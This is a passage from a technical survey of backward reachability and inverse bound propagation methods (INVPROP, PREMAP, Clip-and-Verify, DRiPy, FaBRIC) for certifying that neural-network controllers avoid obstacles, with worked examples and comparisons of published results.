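The preimage contains the points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, which is the square with one corner cut off. The smallest box around it is still the whole square, because either variable can equal 1 if the other is low enough. A loop that passes only this box to the next round therefore gains nothing, and z still ranges from −2 to 2. Using the output constraint lowers the upper bound on z to 0.5 and shrinks the neuron's triangle from an area of 2 to 0.5. INVPROP obtains this bound with α = 1 and a multiplier of 1 on the output constraint. With α = 0, no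 multiplier would tighten the bound.

The smaller triangle becomes useful if the target has another constraint, such as ReLU(z) ≥ 0.4. The first round gives −1.2 ≤ z ≤ 0.5. In the second round, the new triangle raises the lower bound on z to 0.16, which makes the neuron stable, and the third round returns the exact range 0.4 ≤ z ≤ 0.5. Each input must now be at least −0.6, so the input box shrinks too. A loop restricted to boxes would return the full square every time.

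DRIP can find the same bound on z by storing x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 as a half-space and relaxing the network over the resulting polytope. In deeper networks, however, the output constraint can tighten bounds even when a polytope of states cannot. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, let a neuron in the second hidden layer have the input k = 0.5 − |x|, and let the target require ReLU(k) ≤ 0.1. The preimage consists of two intervals, from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 1. Their convex hull is the whole domain, so no convex set containing the preimage can be smaller. The output constraint still lowers the upper bound on k from 0.5 to 0.1, which reduces the area of the triangle relaxation from 0.125 to 0.025.

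### Choosing directions and splitting the input

The intermediate bounds do not depend on the direction c, so INVPROP computes them once and reuses them for every direction. Two directions per variable give a box. For problems with two inputs, Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions at intervals of 9 degrees. They recommend boxes for problems with many dimensions, where evenly spaced directions would be far too numerous. DRIP instead takes its directions from the faces of the target and the dynamics. INVPROP could use the same directions, since it accepts any c.

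Even with perfect intermediate bounds, some looseness remains because the linear program allows neuron values that the exact problem rules out, and because a convex set cannot exactly match a preimage with dents or separate parts. Partitioning the input domain reduces both sources of looseness.

One experiment outside control measured both effects. Kotha and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise when an input is unlike its training data, then bounded the set of inputs that it accepts as familiar. The set was clearly not convex. They compared INVPROP with an exact solver, using 40 directions in each case:

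| Method | Approximation ratio | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer program, no splitting | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP, no splitting | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP, four parts | 1.14 | 12 |

The exact program shows that no single convex set with these directions can have a ratio below 1.47. INVPROP's ratio was 4.39, so most of its excess came from the linear relaxation. Splitting the domain into four quadrants brought the ratio below 1.47 in less than a hundredth of the exact solver's time.

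Some analyses stall even with output constraints. For the controller that returns half the distance between x₁ and x₂, the relaxation over the full square cannot rule out the target at any state. The output constraint therefore excludes no states, whatever the value of its Lagrange multiplier, and INVPROP stalls just as DRIP does.

### Many polytopes instead of repeated sweeps

A competing approach, *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), devotes most of its computation to splitting the domain. It turns each face of the output set into a half-space of inputs, much as DRIP does, and adjusts the slopes α to minimise the volume of the resulting polytope. It then repeatedly selects the part of the domain with the largest excess volume and cuts it in two. Random samples guide these choices, but the bounds do not rely on the samples. The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes. The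 same procedure can produce an under-approximation by using lower bounds on the output where the over-approximation uses upper ones.

PREMAP can split the input region along an input variable or at the point where a neuron switches between inactive and active. In the example with the distance between two variables, splitting at x₁ = x₂ makes the split neuron exact on each side. If the other neuron's bounds are left unchanged, the analysis finds that the variables must differ by at least 1.6, while the true value is 1.8. If the bounds are updated to show that the other neuron is now stable, the analysis gives the exact set with two parts, instead of the four needed when the square is cut into quarters.

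An early version of PREMAP did not account for this second effect. The later version adds a multiplier, β, for each split neuron, which enforces the split just as γ enforces the output constraint. This considerably improved under-approximations for image classifiers. With over-approximations, which collision avoidance needs, the optimised multipliers stayed near zero and the results barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the objective is too flat there for gradient descent to make progress.

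They also compared PREMAP with a newer implementation of INVPROP, using both to bound the states in which each of three controllers prefers certain actions. PREMAP stopped once its approximation ratio fell below 1.25.

| Controller | INVPROP: ratio | INVPROP: seconds | PREMAP: ratio | PREMAP: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.119 | 224.7 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
| Lunar lander | 1.378 | 358.4 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
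| Dubins rejoin | 1.876 | 361.2 | 1.232 | 8.8 |

PREMAP was faster on all three and tighter on two. On a parking task with two inputs, INVPROP was slightly tighter and faster, averaging a ratio of 1.059 in 0.84 seconds, while PREMAP averaged 1.081 in 1.15 seconds. These results reflect how the two implementations split the domain more than the value of output constraints, which PREMAP could also use to tighten its intermediate bounds. They still show that careful splitting can help more than tighter bounds, especially in deep networks, where INVPROP's sweeps take more computation. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, have since made PREMAP at least ten times faster on control tasks. Among other changes, their version propagates bounds again after each split on a neuron.

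### Output constraints in general-purpose verifiers

Most verifiers use the output specification only to decide what to bound. LeCates and Wu, for example, append it to the network as a final linear layer, which can tighten the bound on the specification but not the bounds on earlier neurons. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that later won VNN-COMP 2025. INVPROP fits easily into existing code because its dual objective has the form of a network with an extra connection from the bounded layer to the output.

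These tools usually try to prove that f(x) > 0 for every x in X, where f(x) ≤ 0 would be a misclassification. Only inputs with f(x) ≤ 0 matter for the proof, so the verifier can add f(x) ≤ 0 as a constraint on the output. If the constraints contradict each other, no input in X is misclassified.

On four networks for recognising handwritten digits, each tested on 50 inputs, α,β-CROWN alone verified 149 cases and the extended version 154. DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that tightens neurons with linear programs, verified 133 and took between 13 minutes and two and a half hours per case on average, while the extended version took at most nine seconds. Kotha and colleagues tightened only the last two intermediate layers of an object detector with 167,000 neurons, where the output constraint raised the number of verified cases from 48 to 54 out of 116 difficult ones. These gains are small compared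 with the reduction in volume for the double integrator. Robustness tests start from a small region around one image, where the initial bounds are already fairly tight, whereas a backward analysis may start from the whole operating region.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses such constraints with less computation while a verifier splits a problem into many parts. Bound propagation has already produced linear functions of the input that bound the output and every neuron. The functions for the output and the split neurons give half-spaces that contain all the inputs still in question. The method then minimises or maximises the other neurons' functions again over this smaller region, without another pass through the network.

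It does this in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to fit the half-spaces and recomputes every neuron's bounds over the new box. Complete clipping optimises each selected neuron directly under the half-spaces. With one half-space, this reduces to a dual problem with a single multiplier, β. The dual function consists of straight pieces, so its maximum lies at a breakpoint, and sorting the breakpoints finds it exactly. In the example with z = x₁ + x₂ and the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, the function for the upper bound on z is

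D(β) = −2·|β − 1| − 0.5β

Its maximum is −0.5, at β = 1, so z is at most 0.5. Relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged and still allows z = 2. Neither form of clipping helps with k = 0.5 − |x| until the verifier splits the domain, because no half-space of inputs expresses that constraint, whereas INVPROP tightens k without a split.

Zhou and colleagues counted the subproblems that α,β-CROWN had to examine on three benchmarks from VNN-COMP:

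| Benchmark | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left fewer subproblems, but the extra work on each one made it slower on two of the benchmarks. It helped more on harder problems. In a stability proof for a simulated quadrotor over a large range of states, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22. For a still larger range of states, only complete clipping finished in time.

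*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) instead carries the output constraint back to the input using zonotopes, which are linear projections of a higher-dimensional cube. The input and output sets are projections of the same cube, so a constraint on the output becomes a linear constraint on the cube's coordinates, and therefore on the input. The method then propagates the smaller input set forward and repeats the process. It treats all output constraints and input directions together, whereas INVPROP optimises a separate bound for each.

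A zonotope encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines, which is looser than the triangle. In the example with z = x₁ + x₂, the first round gives z ≤ 1, the same bound INVPROP obtains with α fixed at 0.5. The refinement nevertheless cut the average number of subproblems by 60% on acasxu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and by 65% on a set of text classifiers. The longest time per iteration on acasxu rose from 119 to 303 milliseconds, but the longest time for a complete verification fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

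## Applying inverse bound propagation to obstacle avoidance

In a feedforward network, each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. A neural feedback loop, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + c, does not quite fit this form because the state also enters directly through A, bypassing the controller's hidden layers. Kotha and colleagues remove the bypass by passing a copy of the state through those layers. The controller and a linear plant then form one ReLU network, to which INVPROP applies directly. Several copies of this network in sequence describe the system several steps before a collision.

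### Carrying the state past the controller

The state cannot simply pass through a hidden layer, because a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. One remedy is a pair of ReLUs for each state variable:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This equation is exact, but relaxing it introduces error. If x lies between −5 and 5, both neurons are unstable. With lower lines of slope 0.5, the relaxed pair then allows any value from x − 2.5 to x + 2.5, instead of an exact copy of the position.

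The alternative is to shift the state until it cannot be negative. If m is a lower bound on x, then

x = ReLU(x − m) + m

The neuron's input is never negative, so the neuron is stable and its relaxation is exact. Kotha and colleagues describe both encodings but use the shift because they found that avoiding the extra relaxations helped the optimisation.

Take a controller with two hidden layers, weights W₁, W₂, W₃ and biases b₁, b₂, b₃. The combined network computes

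h₁ = ReLU(W₁ x + b₁),  s₁ = ReLU(x − m)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂ h₁ + b₂),  s₂ = ReLU(s₁)

x' = B W₃ h₂ + A s₂ + (B b₃ + A m + c)

The values h belong to the controller, and the values s represent the shifted state. Since s₁ is never negative, s₂ equals s₁. The last line is the plant equation, with A, B and c included in the weights and bias of the output layer.

This encoding adds one neuron per state variable to each hidden layer. For the double integrator, Kotha and colleagues report layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, which is consistent with a controller that has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, plus two neurons in each to carry the state. Carrying each state variable with a pair of ReLUs would have given 14, 9 and 2. Rober and colleagues used a controller with two hidden layers of 5 neurons for the same plant, which would give 7, 7 and 2. The INVPROP experiment therefore seems to use a larger controller,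 so its results cannot be compared directly with the earlier error figures.

### Control limits as two more layers

Real actuators have limits. If the controller requests an input v outside the range from v_min to v_max, the actuator delivers the nearest permitted value. Two ReLUs in succession reproduce this clipping:

w = ReLU(v − v_min)

u = v_max − ReLU(v_max − v_min − w)

With limits of −4 and 4, a request of 9 gives w = 13 and u = 4, a request of −7 gives w = 0 and u = −4, and a request of 3 passes through unchanged.

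The layer sizes of the quadrotor network match this construction except in the last layer. Rober and colleagues trained a controller with two layers of 20 neurons for a vehicle with six state variables and three control inputs. Carrying the state through the network adds six neurons to each of those layers, for a total of 26. Clipping then needs two layers of nine neurons, three for the control inputs and six for the state. Kotha and colleagues list layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 neurons. The final 3 is unexpected because the next state has six variables, but it would fit an output that contains the vehicle's position and not its velocity.

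Clipping also keeps the controller's outputs within the control limits, so the guarantee no longer requires this as an assumption, provided that the real actuator saturates in the same way.

### Several time steps in one network

To analyze t time steps, Kotha and colleagues chain t copies of the combined network. Each copy ends with a linear layer and the next begins with one, so the two can merge into a single layer. Each copy of the double-integrator network then adds two hidden layers, so ten copies make a network of 21 layers, including the output layer. This network has 190 hidden neurons, 40 of which only carry the state.

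All the copies have the same weights, but each has its own intermediate bounds. The separate bounds matter because the states that lead to a collision in three steps may differ greatly from those that lead to one in eight.

The chain is a symbolic analysis, in which the original obstacle stays the target however many copies precede it.

INVPROP can reuse its earlier bounds when a step is added. The new copy goes in front of the existing ones, which stay the same number of steps from the obstacle, so their bounds on runs that are about to enter it still apply. Kotha and colleagues therefore optimise bounds only for the layers of the new copy and the layer where it joins the rest.

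The one-dimensional system x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), with the target [−0.5, 0.5], shows how this works. Starting from the domain [−3.5, 3.5], the one-step analysis narrows the neuron's input to almost exactly [−0.5, 1]. In the two-step network, this neuron belongs to the second copy and keeps that range, so only the neuron in the new first copy needs tightening. Its lower bound reaches −0.5 in the first round, while its upper bound falls from 3.5 to 2.5, 2.07 and then 2.01 over three rounds. The true two-step set is [−0.5, 2].

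### Where the analysis still needs a bounded domain

Kotha and colleagues note that the input domain in control problems may be unbounded, which makes the intermediate bounds loose or meaningless. INVPROP needs a finite box of states to compute its first bounds, and the shift encoding needs a lower limit m for each variable.

Reused bounds are guaranteed to hold only for states in the domain originally analyzed. In the one-dimensional example, the range [−0.5, 1] came from an analysis of states between −3.5 and 3.5, so it is valid in the two-step network only if the state after the first step also lies in that domain. A run that left the domain and came back to hit the target could violate the reused bounds, and the analysis might then miss its starting state. This cannot happen if the operating region contains every state the system can occupy.

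The shift could cause a similar error. In later copies, m has to be a lower bound on the state at that point in the chain, and the encoding in Kotha and colleagues' appendix computes these bounds by interval arithmetic. A loose bound is harmless because the neuron carrying the state stays stable. If m is too high, the network would replace any state below m with m and then follow a different trajectory from the real system.

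Forward reachable sets could replace the operating region as the domain, again only for a single initial set. This is an inference from the earlier arguments; Kotha and colleagues did not test it. For a collision at step s, the forward set F(k) would bound the input of copy k + 1.

But time-matched forward sets make bounds hard to reuse. The state three steps before a collision belongs to F(5) if the collision happens at step 8, and to F(6) if it happens at step 9. Bounds that depend on F(5) may not hold for F(6), so each collision time would need its own analysis. Bounds computed over a single box around all the forward sets could be reused, but the domain would be larger.

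### Ten steps before a collision

The 2023 double-integrator experiment used a domain from −5 to 5 in both variables and an obstacle covering [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25]. The second variable acts as the robot's speed in the plant's equations, although Kotha and colleagues describe a robot moving across a room. The obstacle therefore represents a position between 4.5 and 5 and a speed of at most 0.25 in either direction.

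They bounded the states that reach the obstacle after one to ten steps. INVPROP described each set with 40 half-planes and did not split the domain. The comparison was with ReBReach-LP, which tightens boxes with linear programs and did use splitting. The results for ten steps were:

| Method | Splitting | Approximation ratio | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | Yes | 4,021.47 | 42.86 |
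| INVPROP | No | 1.46 | 17.89 |

INVPROP's bound was about 2,750 times smaller and was 2.4 times faster to compute, based on the times in the table. The abstract of Kotha et al. rounds these figures to "over 2500×" tighter and 2.5 times faster.

ReBReach-LP's error grew exponentially with the number of steps, while INVPROP's bounds stayed close to the true sets at every step. Both methods handle the constraints from several steps jointly, but only INVPROP uses the target to tighten the bounds inside the network.

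Some of the difference comes from using polygons instead of boxes. If the double integrator's acceleration were zero, the set of states that reach a unit square in ten steps would be a thin, slanted parallelogram, and the smallest upright box around it would have 11 times its area. A 40-sided polygon can fit such a shape more closely. The factor would be different with the real controller, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the polygons from that of the tighter neuron bounds. A factor of about 11 would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

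The ratios are estimates, because Kotha and colleagues measured the areas of both the bound and the true set with a million evenly distributed samples. If these samples covered the whole domain, the looser bound contained at most a million of them, and the true set at most about 250. With 250 random samples, the estimate of the true set's area would typically be off by around 6%. An error of this size hardly matters when comparing ratios of 1.46 and 4,021, but it would matter when comparing two methods that are both nearly exact. The bounds do not depend on the samples.

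The exact hybrid-zonotope method of Zhang, Zhang and Xu is also practical for a controller this small. Any advantage of INVPROP over exact methods should appear with larger networks, which the double integrator example does not include.

### The six-dimensional quadrotor

Rober and colleagues model the quadrotor as three double integrators, one for each direction of movement. The obstacle covers positions from −1 to 1 in the two horizontal directions and from 1.5 to 3.5 in height, with velocities between −1 and 1. The vehicle starts about five units away and approaches at just under one unit per second.

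Kotha and colleagues analysed a single step and bounded only the three position variables, which takes six half-spaces. They compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP, both without partitions and with a uniform grid of 15,625 cells:

| Method | Volume of the position box | Side of a cube with that volume | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, no partitions | 64 | 4 | 11.8 |
| ReBReach-LP, 15,625 partitions | 0.064 | 0.4 | 662.2 |
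| INVPROP, no partitions | 0.0000249 | 0.03 | 213.8 |

The published paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. Kotha and colleagues write that their bound is 257 times smaller than the best earlier one and that INVPROP is 3.29 times faster, but the volumes and times in their table give factors of about 2,570 and 3.10. A misplaced decimal point in either the text or the table would explain the first discrepancy. If the text is right, INVPROP's volume should be about 0.000249. The abstract's figure of 2,500 does not show which is wrong, because an earlier version of the paper already gave that figure for the double integrator.

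Even the smaller factor is a large improvement, but it did not change the safety verdict, because Rober and colleagues had already certified the vehicle with 15,625 uniform cells and the containment rule for one-step sets. Their guided partitioning, with a budget of 750 cells, also certified it in 28 seconds, but Kotha and colleagues did not include this faster method in their comparison. INVPROP was probably not the quickest way to obtain this certificate, although the two groups used different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable.

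A box that bounds only positions may also fail to show that the one-step set lies inside the target. Suppose the target limits both position and speed, and the box lies inside the obstacle. Every state in the one-step set then has a position inside the obstacle, but its speed may exceed the target's limit. A state that exceeds the limit is outside the target, so the containment rule does not apply to it. An analyst could bound the speeds as well, which would take 12 half-spaces instead of six, or define the target by position alone. A network with three outputs, like the one that Kotha and colleagues list, would suit the second choice.

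The result also depends on the range of permitted velocities. Near the obstacle, Rober and colleagues trained the controller to accelerate away from the centre at 4 units per second squared, which adds 2 units to the distance covered in one second. Along one axis, with position measured from the obstacle's centre, a vehicle at 0.5 with a velocity between −1 and 1 moves to between 1.5 and 3.5, outside the obstacle. At the same position with a velocity of −3, it moves to −0.5 and ends with a velocity of 1, which is inside the target. That state belongs to the backprojection set only if the operating region allows such velocities, so a tiny volume reflects the assumed velocities as well as the controller.

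The table gives no volume for the true set, so it does not show how much larger INVPROP's box is. In each direction, position and speed are linked as in the double integrator, so the true set is probably slanted, but the quadrotor test did not include any slanted half-spaces.

Neither experiment tests a higher-dimensional system over multiple steps, which is the hardest case in practice. The double integrator experiment covers many steps with two variables, and the quadrotor experiment covers one step with six. Both plants are linear, with exactly known equations and no disturbances, and the controllers appear to have only 15 and 40 hidden neurons. The results are strong evidence that output constraints can prevent error from building up over time in a small system, but they do not show how tight the bounds would be for a six-dimensional vehicle several steps before a collision.

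### Later work on closed loops

Later papers have adopted parts of this approach, and some no longer need the carrying neurons. Kotha and colleagues had already noted that auto_LiRPA, a bound propagation library, accepts general computation graphs. In such a graph, the state can feed the controller and the plant along separate branches that meet at the next state.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) builds a graph of this kind for the whole time horizon. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, propagates linear bounds through the chained steps and splits the problem at a neuron or a state variable where those bounds are too loose. The graph has a separate input for the disturbance at each step, which the INVPROP experiments lacked. CLIPPER works forward from the initial states and checks whether the system can enter an unsafe region. That region could in principle also serve as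 an output constraint on the same graph.

*BernBRS* is closer to INVPROP. One of its test cases merges a linearised model of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and its controller into a single network with polynomial activation functions. *BernBRS* first computes bounds forward through the network. It then uses the target to narrow the outputs of the last hidden layer, inverts every neuron that it can prove to be monotone, and continues back to the input. It alternates these forward and backward passes for a fixed number of rounds, which resembles INVPROP's repeated sweeps, but its backward pass narrows intervals layer by layer instead of optimising Lagrange multipliers. *BernBRS* also gives an under-approximation, whereas INVPROP gives only outer bounds. The guarantee covers the linearised model, and the paper relates that model to the original simulator only by experiment.

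Some methods bound one step at a time instead of chaining the steps. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a trade-off between bounding one step repeatedly and bounding a graph with a copy of the system for every step, and uses the first approach for its forward sets. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backward one step at a time. It finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which the next state can lie in the target, and notes that no scalable algorithm solves the exact backward problem directly. Its method allows nonlinear plants, whose equations cannot simply be folded into the weights of a ReLU network.

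## Nonlinear plants and splitting the time horizon

DRIP and INVPROP both rely on a linear plant, but many real plants are nonlinear. A car's position, for instance, changes by its speed times the cosine and sine of its heading, and a linear layer cannot multiply two variables. In March 2026, Akinwande and colleagues extended the refinement loop to such plants with an algorithm called DRiPy (Domain Refinement with Polyhedral Enclosures). They also used it in FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification), a verification strategy that analyses most of the time horizon forward and only the last few steps backward. They had outlined the strategy in January, before they had any results, in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, where they called it FaBRe.

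### Enclosing the plant's equations

DRiPy works on systems of the form

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ·(g(x(t)) + π(x(t)) + ε)

Here δ is the length of a time step, g contains the plant's nonlinear equations, and ε is a disturbance that can take any value in a known set E. Because of the disturbance, one state can have several successors, so the backprojection set contains every state from which at least one disturbance in E leads into the target.

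One of the benchmarks, Unicycle, is a simple car with two position variables, a heading θ and a speed v. Its position changes at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, while the controller changes the heading and the speed. An integer program with linear constraints cannot contain a cosine or a product of two variables, so DRiPy encloses each of these functions between two surfaces made of flat pieces. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, developed the construction for forward analysis. For v cos θ it works as follows:

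1. Divide the range of θ at the points where the cosine changes between curving upward and curving downward. On each part, chords bound the curve on one side and tangents bound it on the other.
2. Use the ends of these line segments to lay a grid over θ and v. At every grid point, compute a lower and an upper bound for the product, with enough margin to cover the neighbouring cells.
3. Cut the grid cells into triangles and interpolate both bounds linearly across each triangle. The true product lies between the two surfaces.
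4. Give each triangle a binary variable that selects it. The state must be a weighted average of the selected triangle's corners, and the product may take any value between the same weighted averages of the lower and upper bounds.

How tight the enclosure is depends on how large the cells are. Write c for cos θ, and suppose that v is at least v_l and c is at least c_l in some cell. Then (v − v_l)(c − c_l) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

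v c ≥ v_l c + c_l v − v_l c_l

This is one of the four McCormick inequalities, which are linear bounds on a product. In the middle of the cell, the gap between the product and the best lower bound is a quarter of the cell's area in v and c. If both variables range from −1 to 1, the gap is 1, which is also the largest value of the product. If v lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and c between 0.8 and 1, the gap is 0.01. In a forward analysis of Unicycle over five steps, McCormick inequalities gave a set with 56% less volume than plain interval arithmetic did, and the computation took 24 seconds instead of 20.

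### The loop with integer variables

DRiPy encodes the ReLU controller with one binary variable per unstable neuron, using the exact constraints given earlier for INVPROP's starting problem. To go back one step from a target T, it finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable that satisfies

x' = x + δ·(y + w + ε),  w = π(x),  ε ∈ E,  x' ∈ T,  x ∈ D

where y must lie inside the enclosure of g at x. D is the current domain, initially the system's whole operating region. With n state variables, this takes 2n mixed-integer programs, and their answers form a box. The box becomes the new domain. DRiPy then builds new enclosures and a new controller encoding over it and solves the programs again.

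DRIP's soundness argument carries over, because the enclosures and the controller encoding are valid throughout D.

DRiPy's integer encoding reproduces the network exactly over every domain, so its later passes, unlike DRIP's, do not reduce any error from approximating the controller. Rober and colleagues had already noted that the only errors in this kind of analysis come from approximating the plant and from using boxes for sets that are not box-shaped. Refinement mainly reduces the error from approximating the plant.

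For example, let s be a vehicle's speed. At each step, air resistance reduces the speed by 0.05s², and the controller brakes whenever the speed is above 1:

s' = s − 0.05s² − 0.5·ReLU(s − 1)

Suppose that speeds from 0 to 5 are possible and that the target contains speeds of at most 1.3, which are too slow for the road. The true backprojection set is [0, 2]. Over a domain from 0 to r, a single straight line bounds the drag term from above, since s² ≤ rs. The braking term is exact, so the next speed is at least

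(1 − 0.05r)s − 0.5·ReLU(s − 1)

A pass keeps every speed for which this bound is at most 1.3. The new upper end is therefore 0.8/(0.5 − 0.05r).

| Pass | Domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 5] | [0, 3.2] |
| 2 | [0, 3.2] | [0, 2.353] |
| 3 | [0, 2.353] | [0, 2.092] |
| 4 | [0, 2.092] | [0, 2.023] |

In every pass, the neuron is unstable but adds no error. All the improvement comes from the line above s², which moves closer to the curve as r falls.

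Using more pieces in the enclosure has a similar effect. With two lines that meet at s = 2.5, the first pass already gives an upper end of 2.133. However, each extra piece needs a binary variable, and when a plant's equations couple several state variables, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of coupled variables. Refinement uses few pieces and places them where the dangerous states are.

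A smaller domain can also make the programs easier to solve. A solver begins with the triangle relaxation of each unstable ReLU and then searches over the binary variables. In the example, the lower bound on the neuron's input stays at −1 while the upper bound falls from 4 to about 1, so the triangle's area falls from 2 to about 0.5 and the solver has less to search. A neuron that becomes stable needs no binary variable.

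Akinwande and colleagues measured this effect separately in their 2025 forward analysis. On TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating actuator steadies a cart, they replaced the neurons' intermediate bounds with tighter ones from CROWN. The tighter bounds reduced the number of neurons that needed a binary variable from 126 to 53 and cut the running time by 13%, but did not change the volume of the result. On Unicycle, only five of the controller's 500 neurons needed a binary variable with either set of bounds.

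In the later experiments with CLIPPER, the plant also caused most of the error that mattered. CLIPPER can split either a plant enclosure or a neuron, and Akinwande and colleagues report that its selection rule selected enclosures every time on their standard benchmarks. The earlier and later experiments both started from small initial sets, where few neurons are unstable. A backward analysis that starts from the whole operating region probably has many more unstable neurons in its first pass.

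### Refining several steps together

As with linear systems, DRiPy can box the set after every step (concrete analysis) or put several steps into one program (symbolic analysis). In the March paper, the two-step symbolic program uses the same domain D for the states one and two steps before the target. This is harmless in the first pass, when D is the whole operating region, but it is unsafe if the next pass shrinks D to the box for the state two steps before the target alone.

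Suppose a robot moves one unit towards an obstacle at every step, so that p' = p − 1, and the obstacle covers [−0.25, 0.25]. The robot hits the obstacle in two steps if it starts in [1.75, 2.25]. If this interval becomes the domain for both the starting state and the state after the first move, the program in the next pass has no solution, because the robot must be in [0.75, 1.25] after the first move to hit the obstacle on the second. The analysis then wrongly returns an empty set of dangerous states.

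Giving each step its own domain solves the problem. Akinwande and colleagues describe a hybrid version that first computes a box for each step separately, then uses each box as the domain for the matching state in the joint program. They do not say how the refined runs in their experiments handled the domains of the intermediate states.

### Five steps back from the target

The experiments used three benchmarks from the ARCH competition, an annual comparison of verification tools. TORA and Unicycle have four state variables each. Attitude has six, three for an aircraft's orientation and three for its rates of rotation. For each benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues trained small, medium and large ReLU controllers to imitate a conventional controller that plans by optimisation. The small controllers have three hidden layers of 50 neurons for TORA, one layer of 250 for Unicycle and three layers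 of 32 for Attitude.

DRiPy was compared with HyBReach-MILP, Rober and colleagues' method for nonlinear plants. HyBReach-MILP uses control limits to find a box around the backreachable set, bounds the plant's equations over that box and solves mixed-integer programs with an exact encoding of the controller. It therefore shrinks the domain only once.

Rober and colleagues had used the method to certify a ground robot whose control inputs are its speed and heading. The results also exposed a weakness in the controller. The backprojection sets moved steadily away to the right of the obstacle instead of staying near it, which meant that the controller would drive the robot into the obstacle from some positions there. The training data gave headings as angles from 0 to 2π, so the correct heading was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below the axis, although these are almost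 the same direction. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it had to output π somewhere between those positions, which points the robot the opposite way. The robot in the test started on the left and was safe, but with angles from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the left and made the system unsafe.

The table shows the volume of the bound five steps before the target, and the computation time, for the small controllers:

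| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.144 in 1.1 s | 0.167 in 1.6 s | 0.0416 in 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1,840 in 5,501 s | 151 in 61 s | 40 in 1,898 s |
| Attitude | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 25,700 in 78 s | 125 in 1,166 s |

On Attitude, refinement reduced the bound's volume about 200-fold and took 15 times as long. Volume exaggerates the difference in six dimensions, where this reduction is equivalent to shrinking every side of the box by a factor of about 2.4, but the gain is still large. HyBReach-MILP ruled out little more than a third of Attitude's operating region, which has a volume of about 593,000. DRiPy's first bound covers about 4% of the region and its refined bound about 0.02%. On Unicycle, refinement made the bound about 3.8 times smaller and took 31 times as long.

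The Unicycle time is surprisingly high, because the loop allows at most ten passes, which would take about 606 seconds if each were as fast as the unrefined run. Either the later passes were slower despite their smaller domains, or the refined version did additional work. For the medium Unicycle controller, refinement gave almost the same volume, 42, in only 125 seconds because the loop needed far fewer passes.

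Timeouts explain part of HyBReach-MILP's poor results on the two harder benchmarks. A mixed-integer solver keeps a proven lower bound while it searches for the minimum of a state variable. Akinwande and colleagues stopped each solver call after 900 seconds and used the bound it had reached, which is safe but may be far below the true minimum. HyBReach-MILP often hit this limit, which increased both its total running time and the volume of its sets. On Attitude, it timed out with the standard setting, so they also had to give it a coarser approximation of the plant than DRiPy used.

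On TORA, an easy benchmark that every method finished within seconds, HyBReach-MILP was faster than DRiPy and gave a tighter bound than DRiPy without refinement. HyBReach-MILP represents the plant more precisely, but the resulting programs are harder to solve. DRiPy's advantage on the other benchmarks therefore comes partly from enclosures that a solver can handle in the time available, and partly from refinement. The paper gives no volumes for the true backprojection sets, so it is unknown how much the refined bounds still overestimate them.

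### Letting the two analyses meet

FaBRIC divides a horizon of N steps into k forward steps and m backward steps, with k + m = N. Akinwande and colleagues write F and B for these two numbers. The forward analysis computes over-approximations F(0), …, F(k) of the states that the system can occupy, starting from the initial set X₀. The backward analysis computes P̄(1), …, P̄(m), starting from the target T. The system avoids the target at every step up to N if

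- none of F(0), …, F(k) intersects T, and
- F(k) does not intersect any of P̄(1), …, P̄(m).

To see why, suppose that a run from X₀ is in T at some step s. If s is at most k, the state at that step lies in both F(s) and T, which the first condition rules out. If s is greater than k, let j = s − k, which is at most m. The state at step k lies in F(k), and because the run is in the target j steps later, that state also lies in P̄(j). The second condition rules out any state lying in both sets.

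The simplified robot from the section on forward reachable sets shows how this can help. After one second, its position p along the road is at most 1 and its forward box misses the obstacle, but after two seconds the box covers it. Under the exact encoding, the robot can reach the obstacle in one step only if p is at least 1.25. This is above the forward bound of 1, so one forward and one backward step certify a horizon of two steps. With a second backward step, p would have to be at least 1.125, which is still above 1, so the certified horizon grows to three steps.

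In the combined analysis described earlier, and in the work of Wang and colleagues on linear systems, the backward analysis relaxes the network over domains given by forward sets. FaBRIC replaces the last forward steps with backward steps, so it never computes the forward sets for those steps. DRiPy starts from the operating region and uses F(k) only in the final comparison.

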